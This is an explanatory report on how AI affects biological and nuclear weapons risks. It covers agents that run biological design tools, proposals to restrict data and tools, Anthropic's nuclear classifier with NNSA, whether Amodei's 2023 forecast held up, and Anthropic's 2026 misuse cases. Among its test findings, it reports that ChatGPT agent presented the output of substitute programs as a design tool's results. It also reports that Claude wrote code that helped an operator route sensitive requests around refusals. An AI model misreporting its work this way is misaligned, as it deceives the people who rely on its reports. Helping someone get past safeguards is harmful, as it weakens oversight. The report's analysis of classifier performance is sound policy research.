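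General-purpose AI has changed more, because frontier models now work as agents that can plan a long task and use other software to carry it out. An untrained person might ask an agent to run a biological design tool, a possibility Sandbrink raised in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that an agent could lower the barrier for untrained people without advancing biology. It cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 as evidence that agents can already manage the first steps of choosing and operating several such tools. The forum also expects agents to help experts, for instance by coordinating many tools at once. Its members build these models and have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

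Experts still disagree about who gains most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the chief threat was that AI would make things easier for less skilled groups and states. The weapons specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted a year earlier had expected well-funded states to gain the most. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who studies biological models, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not her concern.

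Part of the disagreement comes from treating design as one task. Agents make the computer work easier, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices with chatbots did far better on most computer-based biology tasks. But most of the Stanford and Arc designs failed when the researchers built them, and an agent that runs a design tool doesn't give its user a laboratory or the skill to work in one. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting similarly said that plausible output from a model is not yet a reliable biological result. They also warned policymakers not to assume that today's bottlenecks will last. Automated laboratories that accept instructions over the internet could make it less necessary for users to have their own laboratory and the skill to work in it.

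Agents also have one advantage over the tools they operate, because they can refuse requests. A novice who needs an agent to run a design tool has to get past the agent's safeguards, and the company behind the agent may notice a suspicious series of requests. An expert who downloads the tool faces neither obstacle. This protection is much weaker if the agent has open weights, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that safeguards built into the tools would compensate.

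Some researchers would rather not use agents for such work at all. Bettelheim and Owens report the view that the future lies in systems built for one scientific purpose, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot pursue other tasks on its own. People who hold this view think the danger comes more from autonomy than from biological knowledge. But the separation seems hard to enforce, because an agent that can write and run code can also run a specialised tool.

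### Would restrictions cost more than they protect?

One way to limit what biological models can do is to limit the data they learn from. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose sorting data about pathogens into five levels, according to how much each type would help a model gain dangerous abilities. The levels resemble the safety levels used to determine which laboratories may handle which germs. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on data at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The Future of Life Institute had cited the 1975 conference in its FAQ as a precedent for a pause.

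Most biological data would stay open under this plan. Axios reports that the restrictions would cover only a small share, such as data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues focus particularly on data that scientists have yet to create, since nobody can take back what is already public. They think data controls may be among the most effective measures because computing power and coding skill are now so easy to get. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives this view some support, as it expects biological models to keep needing large datasets.

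Berke, who helped write the plan, raised the biggest scientific doubt about it, telling Pappas that it isn't clear how training data translate into abilities. A model might need data on a particular type of virus to reproduce a dangerous virus of that type, or it might be able to learn to do so from data on viruses in general. If general data are enough, a narrow restriction would protect little, and a wide one would cover much of the data that medical researchers use.

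NTI would restrict the tools instead. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes its proposal that developers limit access more tightly for riskier tools and check that users have a legitimate purpose. This would leave the data open and let approved scientists use everything, but many high-risk tools are already public. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues a 2025 index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index rated 23% of the most capable tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were already fully open-source, so about one in seven of the leading tools were both. The Frontier Model Forum adds that agents may become able to rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published research, which would make limits on any single tool less useful.

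How much restricting data would harm medicine depends on which research needs the data. The bacteriophage study suggests that the harm can be small, since its model was trained without data on animal viruses and still produced something that might help patients. But people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs, unlike the bacteriophage researchers, do need data on viruses that infect humans. In an outbreak they need them within days, when sharing data on a new virus looks most dangerous. A system of tiers without a fast exception for emergencies could do serious harm. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist who also worked on the DNA screening study, told Pappas that policymakers worry about slowing useful research. Neither side has good figures for how much research a restriction would delay or how many attacks it would prevent.

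One response to this uncertainty is to decide on restrictions now and apply them only when they become necessary. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose an "if-then" plan, in which specific dangerous abilities in biological tools would trigger specific policy responses. They say that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances. The restrictions would hold back medicine only once a threshold had been crossed, but the plan depends on someone noticing in time that it had been. Berke, who also worked on the proposal, thinks American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

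Better screening of DNA orders would probably interfere least with research. Microsoft argues that it "does not regulate ideas or restrict legitimate research", and a scientist with an ordinary order should hardly notice it. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in a remedy that falls mainly on other companies, but the argument is sound. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) recommends putting at least as much effort into using AI for defence as into worrying about the threat, and the screening update is a good example of what that can achieve. Still, screening can stop an order only if the company that receives it screens orders and its software recognises what the customer is asking for.

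## Could AI help someone build a nuclear weapon?

Getting the fissile material for a nuclear weapon, either enriched uranium or plutonium, is much harder than getting past the screening of DNA orders. Nobody can grow more of it from a small sample, as a laboratory can with a germ. States make it in large industrial plants and keep it under guard, so even very good answers from a chatbot wouldn't be enough to obtain it.

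In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country would need to build a nuclear weapon besides the will to do it, including scientists and engineers of several kinds, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. An AI system could do some of the scientists' work, make better use of the computers and perhaps help managers run the project. It could do much less to provide the plants, money or sites.

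Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and a 1 in 10 chance of managing everything else. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. Perfect help with everything else would raise that to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as high but still small. If the group had already stolen the material, the same help would raise its chance from 1 in 10 to certainty. The danger of AI advice therefore depends heavily on how well governments guard the material.

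### What three physicists worked out on paper

In the 1960s, the US government tested how much protection it got from keeping nuclear weapon designs secret. A weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the test, named the Nth Country Experiment after whichever country might get the bomb next. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. It wanted to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone, and the three produced one on paper.

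The three men succeeded using public information from before the internet existed, but they had years of training in physics and the time to work on the problem, so the experiment gives a baseline only for people like them. It doesn't prove that chatbots add nothing, as a sceptic about AI might claim, because it leaves open whether a language model could bring someone without a doctorate to the same point, or get a trained physicist there in much less time. It also involved only one small team, which didn't have to obtain material or build anything, so it showed that the task was possible but not how often such teams would succeed.

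Turning a design into a working weapon takes further skills, many of which people learn only by doing the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers suggest such tacit knowledge is crucial. If countries stopped designing weapons and the designers trained no successors, they argued, the bomb would in an important but limited sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

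Their best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In The Independent, they write that its physicists at first expected making the fissile material to be the hard part and thought turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. So building the bomb is also hard, although the material is the decisive obstacle. Los Alamos is an imperfect comparison, though, because it was doing something for the first time and had to produce a weapon that an air force could use.

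How far AI weakens this barrier depends, as with biological weapons, on how much of the unwritten, or tacit, knowledge can be put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi left that open, defining it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Spinardi added in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998) that the importance of tacit knowledge is always open to debate and that people's views on it tend to follow their interests. For instance, a weapons laboratory asking for money to keep its designers has a reason to stress how much only they know.

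### Why outsiders can't check

In 2023, public evidence about AI and nuclear weapons consisted of brief remarks. OpenAI had nuclear specialists test GPT-4 but published only a few general sentences about what they found. Some experts gave journalists their impressions. Nobody published a controlled study, and the trials that RAND and OpenAI reported early the next year were about biology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) still found relatively little systematic research on whether language models could help nuclear weapons spread. Most scholars of AI and nuclear risk had studied other subjects, such as military command and the stability of deterrence.

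Secrecy is a large part of the reason. Under the Atomic Energy Act, American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it is produced, even by someone who has never worked for the government. An independent researcher who gets a confident answer about weapon design from a model can't tell whether it is right without access to the secrets. A government scientist could tell, but couldn't publish the answer or explain what was right about it. Even saying publicly that the answer was wrong might help a foreign programme rule something out.

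The baseline is secret for the same reason. Showing that a model adds nothing to the internet would mean revealing how much of the correct information is already online. Outsiders therefore can't check a company's claim that its model is dangerous or an official's claim that it is harmless, and the lack of public evidence doesn't support either claim.

AI developers have much the same difficulty. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), companies without realistic information about threats and weaknesses struggle to work out how harm might occur, design good tests, or decide which results should count as a risk. In biology, by contrast, a company can hire virologists, and much of what they know is published in journals.

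President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Energy Department to plan and develop tools for testing whether AI systems could produce output that posed nuclear, biological, chemical and certain other threats, and to develop guardrails to reduce those risks. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already had access to nuclear weapons secrets. A year later, a national security memorandum called on the department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A government and a company can learn from classified tests what a model is able to do, but the public learns little from them.

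### A filter for nuclear conversations

The best-documented government testing comes from a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic has described how the work was organised but has left out the most important information, which is what the models told the testers.

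NNSA then drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company began using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic and announced it in August 2025.

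NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to show NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

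Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts but only 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A set of 300 would therefore have included about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

The classifier got all 80 harmless prompts right, which is good evidence that it doesn't raise false alarms often. If it wrongly flagged 10% of such prompts, its chance of getting all 80 right would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. But if it wrongly flagged 3.7% of them, it would still get all 80 right about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard the test can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 4%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no mistakes.

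The difference matters because most people who ask about nuclear subjects are presumably students, engineers, patients or people following the news. Even a 1% false alarm rate could therefore produce far more mistaken flags than correct ones, as with the software that searched for toxic molecules.

The estimate also assumes that real conversations are like the test prompts, but Anthropic found that they were often less clear-cut. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Another tool, which summarised several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic gave no rate for these mistakes, but they mean that the classifier's false alarm rate in real use is not zero.

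The 94.8% figure has a similar weakness, because it applies to prompts based on NNSA's examples, and people who want to avoid notice may write differently. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who were asking deliberately worrying questions and didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic didn't say how many such questions the classifier missed.

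### Khlaaf's objection and the case for the partnership

A classifier can be good at recognising worrying questions even if Claude couldn't have given useful answers to them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made this point central to her criticism in an October 2025 interview with WIRED. She argued that if Anthropic never trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, NNSA's failure to get secrets out of it wouldn't show that the testers had asked the right questions, because the model might have lacked the information. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite inadequate, and called the exercise security theatre. She also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to such sensitive information.

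Khlaaf knows the nuclear industry's standards, which are far stricter than anything in AI. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), an AI Now Institute report she co-wrote, describes the purpose of nuclear safeguards as deterring the spread of weapons by detecting misused material or technology early. Inspectors do this by tracking the material itself. AI companies also call their conversation filters "safeguards", but these filters do not track material, and it would be a mistake to treat the two as equivalent.

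She is right that red-teaming alone can't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or the testers failed to elicit it. The rest of her argument is less convincing. The Livermore physicists had no access to secrets either, and they still produced a credible design, so keeping secret documents out of a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model is harmless. A more capable model might use public physics to work out information that was not in its training data. The classifier also analyzes the conversation, so it can flag someone seeking help even if the model can't provide any.

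Anthropic justifies the partnership mainly by arguing that neither side could do the work alone. A private company can't know which answers are dangerous, so it would have to guess, and would probably refuse some legitimate coursework and let through some dangerous questions. A government agency knows what to look for but doesn't run the chatbots. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. False alarms do users little harm if they lead only to a second look. Anthropic benefits from appearing careful, and AI companies were competing for government contracts at the time, but neither fact makes the filter less effective.

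Nobody independent can repeat the test, which is a harder problem. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's cybersecurity model. She objects that the company gave no false-positive rates and that the model's limited release kept experts from validating the claims. Anthropic did publish a false-positive figure for the nuclear classifier, but outside experts have neither the prompts nor the list of signs. A panel of cleared experts with no ties to Anthropic or NNSA could examine both in secret and publish only its verdict.

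The partnership also depends on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's products. Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier, but newer models need new red-teaming by people who know nuclear secrets, and a dispute over an unrelated issue could end that testing.

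### Small groups

Experts who have looked at small groups mostly emphasize access to nuclear material. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and a Vienna research centre held a series of meetings with nuclear security specialists and AI developers. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) build on those discussions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They think a group without state backing probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon. They accept that such a group might build a crude device using information that is already public, so they regard access to the material as the main bottleneck.

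The Frontier Model Forum agrees, and suggests that if dangerous knowledge isn't what holds people back, it may be better to test and strengthen the protection of nuclear sites than to concentrate on what AI models know. The specialists still thought AI could help someone plan a theft, because a model can quickly gather and combine scattered public information. They expected this to speed up existing threats rather than create new kinds. Some pointed out that older software could also sift through large amounts of data, so it was uncertain how much the newest models added. At the best-protected sites, a thief would probably still need to get inside.

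These two assessments are not independent, because both came out of the same meetings, and the AI industry's own forum paid for them. The participants left weapon design aside because they couldn't discuss it properly without secret information. Their view that knowledge is not the bottleneck is therefore a long-standing judgement among nuclear experts, not a result of testing AI models.

The judgement still seems sound. A model that makes scattered public information easier to use could increase the number of people able to try to build a weapon, but they would still need fissile material.

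Anthropic's priorities have also shifted away from nuclear weapons. In 2025, its policy on when to strengthen safeguards set a capability threshold for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concentrates on four kinds of catastrophic risk, two involving chemical and biological weapons and none involving nuclear weapons. The company says these aren't the only risks it considers important, so the change reflects its priorities and not a finding that models are useless to a nuclear programme.

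### States

A state can build the plants, which a terrorist group almost certainly can't. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Others have the money and the scientists but have held back, partly because they thought the work was too difficult or expected other countries to catch them. AI could affect both judgments, and Allison and Herzog are among the few scholars who have examined how.

They think language models could replace some of the experts a programme needs, make tacit knowledge less of a barrier, and help with making the material as well as designing the weapon. In their worst case, frontier models would rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. The evidence for this is thin. They cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 to support the claim that a model might guide less experienced staff through building a weapon, but OpenAI said in that report that access to the model was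 not enough for proliferation. Their better argument is that a weapons programme needs mathematics, programming and physics, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make general-purpose models good at all three, even though there are too few weapon designers for any company to build an AI system for them.

Alexander Montgomery, the political scientist who found gaps in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of biological weapons, is more sceptical about AI's role in nuclear weapons. According to Allison and Herzog, he argues that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did in the past when the machinery was complex and their institutions were weak. They reply that AI is different because so many people already use it, and point to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of a military drone force. The comparison is limited because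 hobbyists can't practise making fissile material the way they could buy a drone and practise flying it.

The clearest public example of AI speeding up nuclear weapons work comes from the United States, which has had such weapons since 1945. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that it had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency reported that it had gone from design to flight testing much faster and more cheaply than usual. Aires Tide is not a weapon, and the announcement doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that of the other two technologies. NNSA also had the laboratories, experienced staff and budget already. The example suggests that AI can save time for a state that has everything else it needs, but it doesn't show that AI could help a newcomer build a weapon.

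A newcomer's chances depend a lot on whether other countries would notice. Allison and Herzog model this with a simple index that subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret programme from a state's ability to hide one. On their abstract scale, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. They assume concealment will improve quickly and smoothly, as commercial technology does, before levelling off, while detection will improve in occasional jumps.

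The result depends on the model's inputs. If concealment doubled every two years and detection did not improve, concealment would take the lead after about two years and eight months. Starting detection at 80 instead of 50 would delay this to four years. Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way of organising the question, not a prediction, and they chose the starting values to reflect the common view that detection is ahead today. Concealment also may not improve as fast as AI does, since a large plant doesn't get smaller as AI gets better. They answer that AI combined with new manufacturing methods could make such plants less conspicuous, which is possible but so far undemonstrated.

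A broader study by NTI gives their worry some support. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior experts and named a higher risk of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as one of three main dangers. The interviews cast doubt on the old confidence that governments could find secret weapons programmes. But Shaw and colleagues were studying many technologies, and they state that they did not set out to study how AI could help weak groups. They also describe their findings as a range of opinions, not a consensus.

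Inspectors have concentrated on fissile material for decades because producing it usually requires large facilities or leaves detectable traces. The final work on a weapon can be done in a small laboratory that is very hard to find. AI help with design would therefore mostly speed up the part of a programme that inspectors can hardly see, leaving them less time to act after they detect the production of fissile material.

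AI can help the inspectors too, for example by searching satellite images for unusual activity or trade records for suspicious purchases. Allison and Herzog fear that governments will be slow to use it. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and they gained much stronger powers only after it was discovered.

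## Was the forecast of grave danger within two to three years right?

Most people who warned about AI and weapons in 2023 gave no date, so nobody can say their warnings failed. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026.

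### What Amodei told the senators

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks from AI by when he expected them. He put misinformation and bias in the present or very near future, the misuse of systems that had become good at science and engineering next, and the loss of control over highly autonomous systems further off. He was worried about misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology", but reported findings only for biology.

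Those findings came from a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that certain steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and the experts found that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that the systems of two to three years later could "fill in all the missing pieces", unless companies and governments put appropriate safeguards in place.

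In September, Zuckerberg disputed this kind of claim when he told Harris that anyone could find such instructions on the internet. Amodei had already told the Senate that some of the necessary knowledge was not on the internet and that AI was beginning to provide it.

The extrapolation relied on the growth of computing. Amodei suggested roughly measuring an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and efficiency doubled every year. Together, these imply growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. This wide range measures the inputs to training rather than the resulting model's abilities. Nobody knew how much more computing a model would need before it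 could supply a particular missing step, so the forecast also depended on a judgement about biology.

The forecast became stronger as people repeated it. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that Amodei left out the condition about safeguards when he summarised his testimony aloud. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. The written version is fairer to test because it includes the condition.

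### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

The next day, Anthropic summarised the study in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company had spent more than 150 hours with the experts, who questioned a version of the model without the monitoring that the public version had. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all, and larger models did better.

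Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

The company withheld the questions, answers and scores because it considered the details highly sensitive, so readers could not see where the trend started or how steep it was. Amodei said the company had briefed officials privately and that all of them found the results disquieting. The company had not yet measured the model's advantage over a search engine, which it listed as a very important experiment, so the comparison with the internet was a judgement by the company and its experts.

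Anthropic also never published a list of the missing pieces, understandably, because it might help an attacker. Outsiders in 2026 therefore can't check which of those pieces AI now supplies. They have to test the forecast indirectly, by looking at how capable the models became, how much they helped people without specialist training, and whether anyone tried to use them to make a weapon.

Amodei predicted a substantial risk that the models would become able to help with an attack, and said this could greatly widen the range of people capable of one. He didn't predict that anyone would carry one out. His forecast applied only if nobody added safeguards, and companies have since added them to their products. The forecast can still be checked, though, because companies also test versions without safeguards. Those tests show roughly what the models could do if nobody had acted.

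A forecast of "substantial risk" is also hard to refute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amodei meant a 30% chance of the danger appearing and a sceptic would have said 5%. Amodei would then have given a 70% chance that it would not appear, and the sceptic 95%. If it did not appear, someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the sceptic by only 58% to 42%.

### The models improved roughly on schedule

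In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model would cross the company's capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023, so the baseline does not rise with each new release.

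Anthropic judged the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Some of the experts who tested it thought it made too many critical errors for a whole project to succeed, while others saw notable improvements in certain areas. The company also said it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge. But it saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and it began preparing them, as it later explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

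Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in May 2025, 22 months after the hearing. They included classifiers that check conversations as they happen and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. The company's rules require such measures whenever it can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. The company could therefore no longer rule out the danger, but it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous.

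OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, almost exactly two years after the hearing. It rated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, "High" in biology and chemistry. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and was being cautious. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it thought several small improvements could together push a model over it. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, with the same caveat.

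Some readers missed the caveat, including Fortune (2025), which reported that the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful help. OpenAI had said it could not establish this. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had firm evidence. That is a good reason to approve of the rating, but because OpenAI lacked firm evidence, the rating is poor evidence that Amodei was right.

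The test results behind the rating were mixed:

- On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, all the models scored above 63%, the mark that separated the top fifth of scientists with doctorates from the rest. None reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.
- On finding mistakes in published laboratory methods, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but still scored below the median expert, who got 42%.
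- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made the improvement look larger.
- When SecureBio asked it to use a biological design tool, it failed to install or run the tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

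Outside specialists found no significant help from the model in designing new weapons that would be both feasible and dangerous. OpenAI warned that its tests set only a lower limit on what the model could do, since better prompting or further training might produce better results.

The ratings became less tentative in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold for helping people with basic training as "likely crossed". According to the summary, the model could save even experts substantial time, but Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

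Anthropic also became less confident that its models could not give experts much help. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. It had therefore released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biological questions.

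The part of the forecast about the models mostly came true. In 2023, they supplied expert knowledge unreliably, and by 2025 they were outscoring specialists on several written tests. It is less certain that they could fill in every missing piece by July 2026. Anthropic was the main judge of that, and it had also made the forecast, chosen the threshold and run many of the tests. OpenAI reported a similar view of its own models in 2025, which supports Anthropic's judgment, although both companies relied partly on tests from SecureBio.

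### Help for beginners was slower to appear

The forecast was less accurate about what people could do with the models. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in the summer of 2025, about two years after the forecast, novices with chatbots were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them.

Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI explained part of the reason. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge its advice. An inexperienced user would still lack practical skills. The model also got some details wrong, and these errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the experts still worried about a resourceful novice who kept going.

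Amodei had spoken of a wider "range of actors", which need not include complete beginners. If a model lets a chemist do work that used to require a virologist, the range has widened even though most undergraduates still fail. The laboratory trial with novices doesn't test this, and it doesn't cover the models of 2026. The trials of written plans don't include laboratory work. Beginners had not gained the predicted ability within two years, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether they, or scientists from other fields, had gained it within three.

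In June 2026, 35 months after the hearing, Amodei seemed to think that the danger had not fully arrived. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models already posed real cybersecurity risks and that biological risks "may soon follow". He wanted compulsory outside testing for dangers including biological weapons, and a government power to block the release of models that failed.

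The forecast allowed for safeguards preventing the danger, so one defence of it is that the safeguards worked. They may have prevented some misuse, but they can't explain why novices did so poorly in a trial with the filters off.

The forecast was more clearly right about cybersecurity, one of the four fields that Amodei named in 2023. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that individuals had attacked many organisations at once, which a year earlier would have needed a team of skilled people. The attacks had real victims and led to stolen data. A cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI agent can carry out most of it, while a biological attack still needs someone with materials and a laboratory.

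### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's September 2026 report also gave the first detailed public account of people using its models for research that could support biological weapons. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All five biological cases involved working scientists, not novices.

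In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would have given a virus new or stronger abilities. The request came through a service that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the service's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the work as a fix for needless refusals. Claude also helped edit the scientists' research papers.

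In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this work to its weakest ones. The company estimated that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data and study design.

In the third case, someone used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. The other two cases involved toxins. Both projects had state support and were largely described as a search for medicines, and the classifier again let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, not experts from studying new molecules.

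Anthropic blocked the first requests in the first case. In the other cases, Claude gave at least some help before Anthropic banned the accounts. Many people nevertheless read that Anthropic had "blocked" these efforts, as in the headline of Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

### Were any of them making weapons?

Nobody outside these projects can tell from the published account whether the scientists meant harm. Anthropic declined to say that they did, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon.

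Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, had read the report before publication and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. That claim goes much further than the published report, which does not establish it.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more careful. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the research concerned existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Armies, including the American one, also study diseases to protect their troops. To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to see the researchers' publications and funding, their institutions' connections, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic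 withheld the names.

The scientists had also got round Anthropic's regional restrictions, which Koblentz said could indicate a secret programme or simply a wish to use the best tools. Getting round the restrictions is weak evidence of harmful intent, because any scientist in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude, even to work on a cancer drug. There is better evidence in one researcher's instruction to Claude to keep its descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports, though scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

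Even scientists working on a weapons programme might not know its purpose. Anthropic pointed out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI company sees only users' conversations with its AI, so it may know even less about what the people in charge intend.

The wider figures are also a reason for caution. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many of the rest were worrying. It took its cases as evidence that states of concern were using Claude for dual-use research, but not as evidence that a biological threat made possible by Claude was imminent.

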